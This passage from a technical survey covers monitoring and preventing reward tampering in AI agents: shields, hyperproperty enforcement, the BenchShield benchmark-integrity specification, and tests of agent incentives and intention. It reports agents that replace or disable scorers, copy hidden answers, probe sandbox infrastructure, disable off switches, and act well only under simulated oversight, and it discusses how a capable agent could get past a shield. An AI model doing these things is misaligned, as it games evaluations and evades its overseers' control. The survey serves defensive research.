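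*Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) studies monitors that take over a system's outputs when it is about to break a HyperLTL rule. It covers formulas whose only quantifiers are "for all traces". The difficulty of enforcing them depends on whether the runs happen side by side or one after another.

If a fixed number of runs proceed in parallel, the monitor can treat them as one large system and turn the rule into an ordinary LTL formula about that system. It then solves a parity game, in which each state has a number and the monitor wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. This winning condition can express any LTL formula, including liveness properties. As with a shield, the monitor computes the winning region in advance and steps in when an output would leave that region.

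Most of the computing time is spent before monitoring begins. For two runs of a protocol that controls access to a shared resource, building and solving the game took 313 seconds, and the monitor then processed 10,000 steps in less than 0.2 seconds. With more than two runs, building and solving the game had not finished after two hours.

When runs come one after another without limit, Coenen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a monitor could enforce a given formula. The monitor would need a strategy that works for every possible series of future runs, and each finished run restricts what later runs may do. A weaker monitor guarantees only that the current run ends acceptably, which may leave the next run with no acceptable outcome.

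They exclude formulas that require some run to exist, because the missing run could always come later, so a monitor would never have grounds to step in. This rules out enforcing generalized noninterference, which requires a third run to exist for every pair of runs.

Even where the noninterference rule for reward functions can be enforced, enforcing it can have a perverse effect. Suppose a monitor controls the reward function's settings, and the persuadable user from the earlier example takes part in two runs with the same background conditions. In the first run, the agent flatters the user and an update follows. The rule compares pairs of runs, so this run alone cannot break it, and a monitor that intervenes only to prevent violations lets the update through. In the second run, the agent waits and no update arrives. The rule requires the same reward function as in the first run, so the monitor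 has to install the change that the flattery produced.

To prevent this, the designers have to specify which run the others must match. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) mentions a technique called secure multi-execution, which runs a program several times and replaces secret inputs with default values. To apply this to reward tampering, the designers could run a second copy of the system in which all the agent's actions are replaced with "wait", and use the reward function from that copy in both. This is equivalent to the counterfactual reward function with waiting as the safe policy. It works if software alone determines the updates to the reward function, but not if they depend on a user the agent can flatter, because the user can't be copied.

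### The missing comparison run

Even a monitor that only has to detect violations needs other runs for comparison. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a tool that stores earlier runs and checks each new run against them. In deployment, though, a user's mood, knowledge and circumstances differ from one conversation to the next, and the noninterference rule does not apply to two runs with different background conditions.

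Suppose the background conditions consist of 60 independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. There are then 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible combinations. A million runs form about 500 billion pairs, and the chance that at least one pair has matching conditions is less than one in two million. A log of these runs would almost certainly satisfy the rule, even if the agent had manipulated every user.

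The designers could record fewer facts so that more runs match, but unrecorded differences between users would then cause false alarms. A simulator avoids both problems because it can start two runs from the same state, but it can't show how a real user would have reacted.

### Why there is no incentive to block

Whether an agent has an incentive to tamper is settled before it acts. In the three-action game, an agent with the incentive and an agent without it can produce the same run, and a monitor that watches their actions then can't tell them apart. The monitor could force both to wait, but that wouldn't change what either agent maximizes.

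Someone who knows how the designers built the agent has more evidence. Everitt and colleagues suggest, for example, that agents trained with Q-learning may naturally ignore time-inconsistency, while some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns the value of the behaviour the agent follows, may naturally consider it. Anyone who reads the training code can see which method it uses before the first run.

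Some consequences of a design do show up as events, and a monitor can check those. One is which reward function the agent used to score its plans. The rule could be

G (act → current),

where "act" labels each position at which the agent chooses an action, and "current" means that it scored its plans with the reward function in force at that moment. This is a safety property of a single run, so a monitor can halt the agent before it acts on a wrongly scored plan.

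The monitor can supply the label by recalculating the scores from the agent's log. At the start of the three-action game, the plan (diamond, flip, rock) scores 2 under the current function and 4 if the score takes the flip into account. The plan (diamond, wait, wait) scores 3 either way, so if the agent chose it and logged only that plan, the monitor could not tell which way the agent had scored its plans. The log therefore has to include rejected plans.

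Logged predictions can also show whether the agent considers time-inconsistency, because an agent that considers it and an agent that ignores it predict different third actions after a flip. Both agents pass the rule above, but only the agent that considers time-inconsistency has a reason to protect its reward function from the user.

These checks assume that the logged scores are the ones that determine the action. An agent could log one calculation and act on another, or a trained network could choose actions without calculating scores. Designers can avoid the first problem by scoring plans in a protected program and executing only the plan it ranks highest. They would still need the causal argument to conclude that an agent built this way has no reason to tamper.

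### Getting past the shield

Every guarantee for a shield or monitor assumes that the agent can't interfere with it. Schneider requires that the monitor receive a correct and complete record of the program's steps, and that the program be unable to write to the monitor's memory or change its rules. Ligatti and colleagues list similar conditions among the standard assumptions of their field. Because the theorems assume these conditions, they can't be used to show whether a particular agent could violate them.

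Even a complete record is hard to achieve. Schneider discusses a rule against sending messages after reading a file, and notes that there may be many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system. A designer has to find them all. The designer must also find every way of writing to a reward function, and a capable agent may know some that the designer has missed.

A standard agent also has a lot to gain from looking for a way past the shield. In the version of the game with "unlock", an honest agent earns 1,000 over a run of 1,000 actions. An agent that plays "diamond", "unlock", "flip" and "rock" and then waits earns 3 + 997 × 2 = 1,997. Once the diamond is in the goal, a failed attempt earns as much as waiting, so the agent loses no reward by trying. A shield around such an agent has to withstand every attempt, and a more capable agent will make better attempts.

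An agent with no incentive to tamper does not look for gaps in its safeguards. Everitt and colleagues describe their design principles as robust to reward tampering however capable the agent becomes. Current-reward-function optimization also removes the gain from every way of changing the reward function, including ways nobody has listed. However, they address only whether the objective is right, not whether training produces a system that pursues it. Their designs also allow accidents, which a shield can prevent.

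The ignoring agent shows how the two can support each other. Suppose it plays the four-action game and chooses with equal probability among actions it considers equally good. Without a shield, it flips the sign by chance and later pushes in the rock in 5 runs out of 9. To do the same with the shield that "unlock" can switch off, it would have to choose "unlock" second (probability 1/3) and "flip" third (probability 1/4). This happens in 1 run out of 12, whereas a standard agent that understood the game would do it every time.

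A shield that installs the user's corrections is less suited to a considering agent than to an ignoring one. A considering agent expects the corrections to lead to less reward under its current reward function, so it has a reason to disable the shield. An ignoring agent has no such reason, provided that the shield only changes the reward function and doesn't otherwise interfere with the task.

The two safeguards can still fail together if they depend on the same mistaken assumption. If the designers are wrong about which program computes the reward, the shield will protect the wrong program, and the diagram will show that the agent has no reason to change that program.

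## How well do rules on the reward path work for language-model agents?

Rules about how a score is produced can catch most known exploits in tests of language-model agents if the testing software records the right events. Keeping the scoring program out of the agent's reach prevents many of the same exploits. Neither approach can ensure that an accepted answer meets the designers' intent or show whether an agent has a reason to tamper.

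### How often current agents cheat

A benchmark for language-model agents gives an agent a task, usually on a computer it controls with typed commands, and a program scores the result. The score serves as the reward, even if nobody trains the agent on it.

Gray Swan's tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026 it covered 20 models. The table combines figures from the tracker with figures from InternetUA's news report on the results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

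| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates for tampering alone are therefore probably lower.

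The rates also depend heavily on the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that passed. In everyday programming, Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. When the instructions in Kouremetis's tests listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under some of the warnings, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, so someone still has to check whether agents follow the rules they are given.

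### Six rules and a question

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, apply a temporal specification to the whole route from a task to its score. They divide every test into six phases:

1. Set-up or reset, when the infrastructure prepares the task.
2. The agent phase, when the agent works on it.
3. Handoff, when the agent's declared outputs pass to the scoring side.
4. Outcome computation, when tests or another scoring procedure judge the outputs.
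5. Reward collection, when the infrastructure reads the score.
6. Release, when logs, scores or feedback become available.

The specification tracks six types of event. A resource can become visible to someone ("expose"), or someone can change or control it ("mutate"). The other four are a handoff, a run of the scoring procedure ("verify"), the reading of a score ("reward") and a release of information. Individual keystrokes, network packets and system calls stay outside the model, which keeps it small enough to check. Six rules say which events are acceptable:

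| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| I1, observation | Protected material, such as hidden answers, stays hidden from the agent |
| I2, authority | The agent does not control anything that belongs to the scoring side |
| I3, handoff | The agent's work reaches the scorer only through declared outputs |
| I4, reward provenance | The reported score comes from the trusted scorer's output |
| I5, failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and malformed outputs never count as success |
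| I6, release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files do not leak protected material or contaminate later runs |

Zheng and colleagues write the rules in TLA+, a specification language based on temporal logic. Each rule is an invariant. The fourth, for example, amounts to

G (reward → trusted),

where "reward" labels the reading of a score and "trusted" means that the score came from the scorer's own output. The state also records earlier events, such as which resources the agent has seen or modified.

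A program called TLC then checks the model. With all the protections on, no bad state should be reachable, and switching off a protection should produce an example of a violation. TLC also checks that at least one honest run is possible, because a model in which the agent can do nothing would satisfy the rules trivially. Passing these checks does not show that a real operating system enforces the model's limits.

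A seventh condition, I7, is that the accepted evidence means what the benchmark's designers intended. The model records this as a question for review but does not enforce it. In one run, an agent that had to match customer records found the answers published online and submitted a file based on them. The file had the right format and content and arrived through the right channel. In another run, the agent had to prove a theorem and submitted a file that switched off part of the proof checker. The scorer ran in a separate environment but still gave full marks, because the instruction to skip the check was inside the file it was supposed to accept.

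Control over the scoring program (I2) or the source of the score (I4) is reward function tampering in the sense used here. Copying hidden answers is harder to classify because it leaves the code that computes the reward intact. It resembles input tampering if the designers relied on the submitted file to show what the agent had worked out itself.

### Checking a real run

To apply the rules, someone has to specify which files hold hidden answers, which belong to the scorer and which the agent may hand over. BenchShield calls this information a task binding, and it does much of what a labelling function does. The software derives most of it from the task's files, and the people who wrote the task supply what it cannot infer. A missing entry appears as a gap in the evidence and cannot hide a path that the software has already found.

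Before a run, BenchShield builds a graph of what each component can read, change or pass on. It traces four kinds of influence through this graph: the agent's control, protected information, failures, and leftovers from earlier runs. A path is exposed if any of them reaches a point where it could break a rule. During the run, probes in the infrastructure record which of the possible events occur. Language models review questions of meaning, such as whether a downloaded file contained answers. They can add labels to the evidence but cannot delete recorded events.

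BenchShield then gives one of four verdicts:

- "Checked" means that the run satisfied every active check.
- "Vector exposed" means that a forbidden path exists but there is no evidence that the agent used it.
- "Agent violation" means that the agent used a forbidden path or tried to.
- "Inconclusive" means that the evidence is missing or contradictory, or that the software does not support the set-up.

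Recording the agent's own actions is not always enough to detect tampering. One agent had to write a program that planned movements for a simulated robot. The program secretly changed the robot model that the scorer used, so that almost any movement would pass. The agent itself wrote only to permitted files while it was working. The forbidden change happened when the scorer later ran the program, so even in a complete log it would have appeared as the scorer's action. BenchShield attributed the violation to the agent only because a language model read the program and its revision history.

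### Results on recorded exploits

Zheng and colleagues assembled 456 trajectories (full records of runs) from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Human annotators found reward hacking in 314 of the 456, or 69%. The collection is selective and includes exploits that people deliberately elicited, so this figure is not an estimate of how often agents cheat.

Agents typically did legitimate work before trying an exploit. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%, so checking only the initial set-up or the final answer would miss much of what happened. Many exploits took several steps. For example, an agent might gain control of part of the scoring process and then use it to supply the score.

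BenchShield's check before the run found the complete sequence of broken rules for 77% to 100% of the exploits, depending on the benchmark. BenchJack, an existing scanner for benchmark flaws, found it for 23% to 94%. Both ranges combine five attempts per task. A single attempt by BenchShield found the complete sequence for 66% to 95% of the exploits on average. These figures cover only exploits whose steps should be visible in the task's files, except for one that the researchers counted as a miss.

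To test the verdicts on individual runs, the researchers chose 60 tasks that the advance check could not settle, and tried to produce three types of run for each. Of the 180 combinations, 36 were impossible to run. The other 144 gave these verdicts:

| Type of run | Checked | Vector exposed | Agent violation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no exposed path | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, exposed path | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
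| Exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield reached a verdict in 126 runs (87.5%), and 121 of those verdicts (96%) were right. If inconclusive results count as failures, its accuracy is 84%. It passed no exploit as "checked", but it labelled three honest runs as violations. The exploit runs were replays of recorded trajectories from the same collection, and the honest agents on exposed tasks had guidance towards an honest solution. The test is therefore good evidence that the records can separate known exploits from honest work, but weaker evidence that they can do the same for exploits nobody has seen.

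For comparison, the researchers asked a language model to detect reward hacking from the task description, the transcript and the final result, without infrastructure records. It was right 36% of the time, worse than chance. It flagged 62.5% of the honest runs but only 35% of the exploits, which suggests that the sample was unusually misleading. The test also used just 40 trajectories and a simpler yes-or-no question, so the gap between 36% and 96% does not precisely measure what the extra records contribute.

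Transcript monitors can still be useful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in agents' reasoning and actions. AISI refined the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples of cheating. It treats the rates of cheating the monitor detects as lower bounds.

BenchShield can reach a verdict from recorded events alone in under two minutes, without a language model. The full process, including semantic review, costs about $5 to $10 per run.

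### What isolation removes

Zheng and colleagues also examined which exploits each of six standard protections would have made impossible. The most effective protection is to run the scorer in a separate environment that receives only the declared outputs. For each of the first four rules, this would have prevented the recorded exploits in 82% to 95% of the tasks that had any.

Other protections are less effective. Hiding the scorer's files until the agent has finished gives most of the same benefit for I1. Making the task's files read-only removes about a third of the exposure under I2, and giving the agent an account with fewer privileges removes roughly half the exposure under I1 and I2. Restricting system calls and blocking network access each remove about 2%, because most recorded exploits were local and did not depend on low-level system access.

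No form of isolation reduces exposure under I5 or I7, because both depend on how the scorer interprets its input. A scorer that treats a crash as a pass will do so in any environment, so the remedy is to change the scorer. For example, the benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives zero if the agent's program fails to build, if fewer tests run than expected or if grading takes too long. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a method that repairs scoring code after someone finds an exploit, and tests the result against stronger agents.

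The percentages for isolation come from analysing old runs, not from rerunning agents with the protections in place. An agent blocked from one way of cheating may look for another, as happened when Kouremetis's warnings led agents to cheat through the infrastructure instead of web searches. Isolation could therefore reduce cheating by less than these percentages.

The release phase matters because agents can learn exploits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat that a checker had accepted, 94% of agents cheated. Most also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". If agents share a log of earlier attempts, designers may therefore need a release rule that keeps detected exploits out of the log.

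### Exposed paths, used paths and incentives

BenchShield's advance check works much like the graphical test for a causal influence diagram and has similar weaknesses. For example, both can miss a danger when a connection is left out. In one test, an agent found a management service in its sandbox, the restricted environment where it was working, and used it to place files in a protected folder. No task file mentioned this service, so no analysis of those files could have found the route.

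An exposed path shows that tampering may be possible, and a used path shows that the agent tried it, but neither shows that the agent had an incentive to tamper. In the record-matching task, one agent worked from the records it had received and another copied the published answers, and both earned full marks. An agent that cared only about the score had nothing to gain from copying if it could do the task honestly. Copying might save effort, but the score does not measure effort. The agent that used the management service earned no marks because the scorer rejected its files, yet its attempt still counts as a violation. Determining whether an agent had a reason to cheat requires knowing what it was pursuing, which would take experiments on trained models.

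BenchShield also makes no claim about a form of noninterference. Some benchmarks have several roles, each with private information, and designers may want one role's secrets to have no effect on what another role observes. BenchShield treats all the roles as one untrusted agent unless the task binding separates them. Even with separate roles, the six invariants could not express a strict version of this requirement, because that version involves comparing different runs.

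A monitor can track the flow of information within one run, which is more cautious than comparing runs but doesn't require a second one. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. Much like the edit automata described earlier, it keeps the changes and sends the requests only if the rules permit them. If a program reads a secret file and then writes another file, Tether treats the second file as secret too, even if nothing secret went into it, so it can block harmless actions.

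On two sets of programming tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope, but it also wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one set and 5.0% on the other. Sistla and colleagues exclude from that scope attacks that break no information-flow rule, and argue that no formal safeguard could stop these without making the agent less useful. BenchShield's seventh condition covers similar cases.

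### Temporal rules for other purposes

Several other recent systems apply temporal rules to language-model agents, mostly to enforce procedures or prevent security breaches. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, whose rules are the closest of these to the formulas in earlier sections and are based on LTL over finite traces. One rule allows a refund only after a policy check, which is the same form as the earlier rule against pushing a rock before visiting the user. ContrAgent checks each proposed tool call (a request to use a program or service) before it takes effect. On customer-service tasks, it raised the share of forbidden requests correctly blocked from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted requests was 90%, compared with 91% without supervision. When the rules were put in the model's instructions instead, the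 system blocked 94% of forbidden requests but succeeded on only 64% of permitted ones. With a weaker model, the instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden requests, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that checks tool calls while the model is writing them and makes the model try again if a call would break a rule. In retail and airline tasks, this raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed more tasks.

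Monitors that check only tool calls can miss what a program does once it starts. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore enforce rules such as "run the tests before committing" inside the operating system, where a commit hidden in a script is still visible. They also examined 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 software projects and found that 16% depended on the order of events or on how data moved between them. *LEANGUARD* (2026), *VIGIL* (2026) and *Agentproof* (2026) describe other languages for rules about the order of an agent's steps, and *AgentSpec* (2025) describes rules triggered by particular events, such as a large payment.

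BenchShield appears to be the only one of these systems designed to protect the scoring process. Its developers write that no earlier formal model covers the integrity of benchmark rewards. The others could express some of the necessary rules. For example,

G (handoff → G ¬write)

means that once the agent has handed over its work, it never again writes to the scorer's inputs. ContrAgent already uses a formula of this form to keep a file unchanged after a check. But it relies on the surrounding software to report events correctly, and Xiao and colleagues leave the defence of that channel outside their scope. A monitor of tool calls would also have missed the robot program that acted only when the scorer ran it. To protect a score, these systems would mainly need reliable labels from the scoring side.

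Benchmark developers more often build such rules into the software than write them as formulas. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, the marking criteria enter the agent's environment only after its turn ends. The software reads the grade from the grader's own output, checks that nobody has altered the grader, and records signs of tampering. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) measures the integrity of the evaluation alongside the score. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in its tasks and automatically flags any agent that uses one. The flags are reliable for planted loopholes but don't cover others that an agent might find.

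## What does each approach need to know about the agent's internals?

Designers need control over an agent's objective, and usually over how it plans or learns, to remove its reason to tamper. They can block tampering as it happens while knowing almost nothing about the agent, but they need a good model of its environment. A trained agent may pursue a different objective from the one its designers gave it, and a causal influence diagram of the intended objective would not show this. Tests that change the environment and observe the agent's response can reveal some of these cases.

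### The requirements compared

| Approach | What it needs from inside the agent | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical test for an incentive | The objective the agent maximizes | Knowledge of which variables can affect which |
| Current-reward-function optimization | Access to the objective used in planning, a model that predicts states, and a reward function private to the agent | Nothing further, if the current reward function is correct |
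| Belief-based rewards | Beliefs that the reward function can read, and a private predictive model | Observations that sometimes reveal progress on the task |
| Path-specific objectives | Control over the objective | A causal graph, and an estimate of what the protected variable would have been |
| Shield | Only the action the agent is about to take | A model of the environment, reliable labels, and protection from the agent |
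| Noninterference check | Nothing | Runs with the same background conditions and different actions |

Current-reward-function optimization needs a place in the program where the agent scores its predictions, so that designers can choose which reward function it uses there. A chess program has such a place, but a language model trained by reinforcement learning usually doesn't, because training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs earn more reward, and no separate part of the network does the planning. Everitt and colleagues note that most of their designs either evaluate the future with the current version of a component, such as the reward function or the predictive model, or rely on a hidden variable that the agent can't influence, such as the intended reward function. Designers using the first kind must be able to identify the component. The second kind is harder to specify and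 takes more computation.

Belief-based rewards need the agent's beliefs to be both readable and private, which can be hard to achieve together. If operators read the beliefs and act on them, the beliefs affect the world, and the agent might then gain by changing its predictive model to reassure the operators. A reward program could read the beliefs without showing them to anyone, but then nobody would check that it reads them correctly.

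A shield can treat the agent as a black box, because the same shield blocks "flip" for any agent that plays the three-action game. But the agent's learning algorithm affects whether it learns to get around the shield. In an earlier experiment with a learned filter on actions, the agent found inputs that fooled the filter.

### Why the learning algorithm matters

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, mention that case as a reason to study how agents respond when something replaces their actions. The replacement could come from a shield, a supervisor with an off switch or a damaged motor. In their model, the action that takes effect can depend on the agent's whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who first tests the agent in simulation.

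They compare four algorithms, which differ mainly in how they value the state that an action leads to:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually takes effect.
- An evolution strategy skips this step. It tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward.

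For Q-learning, the value of action a in state s satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Nothing in this equation refers to the replacement of actions. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore arrives at the same values as it would if every action took effect, provided that the agent's experience covers every action in every state often enough. Virtual Sarsa does too, under similar conditions. Empirical Sarsa allows for replacements at later steps but not at the current one, and the evolution strategy allows for both.

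In one of their tests, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earns 2 for completing the task and 3 for exploiting the flaw. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent gets −3. The table shows what the agents learned in this game and two others.

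| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Disables its off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploits | tries to exploit | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | real | exploits | tries to exploit | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploits | tries to exploit | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | real | completes | exploits | yes | no |

In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and then exploit the flaw in reality. The Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents triggered the supervisor's check every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that these may be the most desirable agents, even though they earn less reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

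In the third game, drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored any interference with their later actions, whether it was useful oversight or self-inflicted damage. Agents that ignore time-inconsistency have the same strength and weakness, since they don't resist corrections to their reward function but don't resist accidental changes to it either.

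If a user changes the reward function, the agent's later actions differ from those its present policy would choose, much as if someone had replaced them. This similarity is behind the earlier suggestion by Everitt and colleagues that Q-learning may ignore time-inconsistency while some variants of Sarsa consider it. Virtual Sarsa, however, behaves like Q-learning. Researchers had earlier proposed that the difference depends on whether an algorithm evaluates the policy it is following, but Langlois and Everitt's results rule that out, because both versions of Sarsa do this and yet behave differently.

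Q-learning does not by itself remove the reason to tamper. In the three-action game, a Q-learning agent trained on observed reward would still learn (diamond, flip, rock), because it learns to predict the higher reward that follows a flip. To remove the reason, designers also have to make the agent score its plans with the current reward function.

The agent's behavior also depends on which actions the training software records. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky because the software recorded the random actions that took effect. If it had recorded the actions the agent chose, the agent would have treated their strange results as part of how the environment works and learned to avoid the whisky. Designers who control these records can therefore decide which kinds of interference the agent takes into account. If a shield always blocks "flip", the agent never experiences a flip, so the condition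 for the Q-learning result fails and the value the agent assigns to flipping may be little more than its starting guess.

### When the agent learns a different goal

All the claims about incentives concern the objective that designers write down. Everitt and colleagues address only whether this objective is right, a problem called outer alignment. The trained model may still have learned a different objective, which is a failure of inner alignment.

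Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, describe experiments with the video game CoinRun in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. A diagram of the training objective would have shown the coin on the path to utility, but the agent had learned to reach the end of the level.

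The same could happen with tampering. Suppose designers train two agents in a version of the three-action game without a flip button. One learns to value diamonds in the goal, and the other a high observed total. Both play (diamond, wait, wait) and earn 3, so their behavior in training is identical. If the designers then add the button, the first agent doesn't use it and the second plays (diamond, flip, rock). Using a training objective that gives no reason to tamper would not have revealed this difference.

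In METR's tests, o3 replaced the scoring program even though its scores earned it no reward, which seems to be a real example of tampering without a reward incentive. Removing the incentive removes one cause of tampering, but designers still need evidence about what the trained agent is pursuing.

### Finding the agent by experiment

One way to get such evidence is to change how the world works and see whether the agent adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice can go left or right and slips the wrong way 25% of the time. If the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, going right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If the experimenters move most of the cheese to the left and the mouse has time to learn this, it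 will switch sides. A rock blocking a pipe would stay the same if someone changed the pipe, so it is not an agent.

The same kind of experiment can identify the agent's utility. The mouse also responds to changes in how slippery the ice is, but only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenters broke that connection, the mouse would stop responding to the ice, which would show that its position was only a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that labels each variable as a decision, a utility or neither. They prove that it recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

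This helps with Carey's earlier example, in which the choice of utility node determines whether a Q-learning agent has an incentive. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts their reward. If a diagram treats only the critic as an agent, with the aim of predicting accurately, the system appears to have no incentive to influence the world. If a diagram treats the whole system as a single agent, the incentive to influence states and rewards reappears. Their algorithm finds two agents with different utilities, so the single-agent test doesn't apply.

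They partly concede the objection about learned goals in their definition. A policy that no longer learns usually can't adapt to a changed world, so they generally count the training process as the agent, not the policy it produces. This suggests testing for tampering by training the same system twice, once with a working flip button and once with a disconnected one. If the system learns to press only the working button, training is responding to the effect of the flip.

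Kenton and colleagues also find a weakness in the graphical test. *Agent Incentives* proposes that a content recommender should maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The diagram has no path from the user's later opinions to the predicted clicks, so the recommender seems to have no incentive to influence those opinions. But engineers might have trained the click model on past users whose opinions had already been changed by recommendations. If people responded to recommendations differently, the data, the click model and the recommender's choices would be different too. So the recommender would be adapting to how it influences people, although no arrow in the diagram shows this.

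Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical test is reliable only if the rule for each non-decision variable is independent of the rules for the other variables. Current-reward-function optimization could fail for the same reason. If the current reward function came from the feedback of manipulated users, it may already favour manipulation. The designers therefore need to know both the current reward function and where it came from.

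### Testing what an agent intends

Ward and colleagues propose a test for whether an agent intended an outcome. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so its destruction was a side effect.

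The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π̂. The agent intends a set of outcomes if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with those outcomes as they would be under π],

and if no smaller set of outcomes would do. The guarantee can also apply only in some circumstances, to allow for outcomes that the agent gets by luck. Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical criterion for intention is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive. The difference is that an instrumental control incentive concerns optimal policies, whereas intention concerns the reasons for the policy an agent actually has.

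Suppose an agent in the three-action game picks the plan (diamond, flip, rock). Testers now guarantee that the sign will be reversed after the second action whatever the agent does, and the agent knows this. It can now earn 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 with (diamond, rock, wait), compared with 4 for its original plan. Because the guarantee makes another plan better, the agent intended to reverse the sign when it chose the original one.

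An ignoring agent might flip at its second action because it has to choose among equally good options. It scores its plans with the current sign, so the guarantee changes none of its scores. If it breaks ties by a fixed rule, it will still flip, so the test finds no intention. Both agents produce the same original run, but the test can tell them apart because it uses a second run in a changed environment.

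Testers can check whether an agent intends an outcome without knowing its utility. Under the behavioural definition of intention, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the formal one if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policies only for a strict gain. An agent that breaks ties at random could fail the second condition, so testers would have to compare how often it switches with and without the guarantee.

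In CoinRun, the original agent kept running when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course. Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an early language model from OpenAI. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at the fruit until the user did. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting.

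Another GPT-4 example shows how the test can mislead. The model translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More plausibly, naming the explosive led the model either to recognize what the text was or to give more weight to avoiding harm. A test for tampering could fail in the same way, because telling an agent that its score is already guaranteed may remind it that someone is watching the score.

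An evaluator can also test the size of an incentive by varying the chance that tampering works. Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses a similar idea in an algorithm that mixes two changed environments and searches for the mixture at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose the flip button in the three-action game works with probability q, and the agent has to commit to a plan in advance. The plan (diamond, flip, rock) earns 4 if the button works and 2 if it doesn't, for an average of 2 + 2q. Honest play earns 3, so an agent that maximizes observed reward should start tampering when q passes 50%. An agent that maximizes intended reward should not tamper at any value of q.

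### Early experiments with tampering

Researchers have also trained agents with and without a reason to tamper and compared the results. Some early tests used REALab, the simulated world in which movable blocks store the agent's feedback. In one task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the run. Kumar and colleagues describe how three agents behaved, though only in qualitative terms:

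- An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. Moving the blocks changed its observed reward far more than any apple did.
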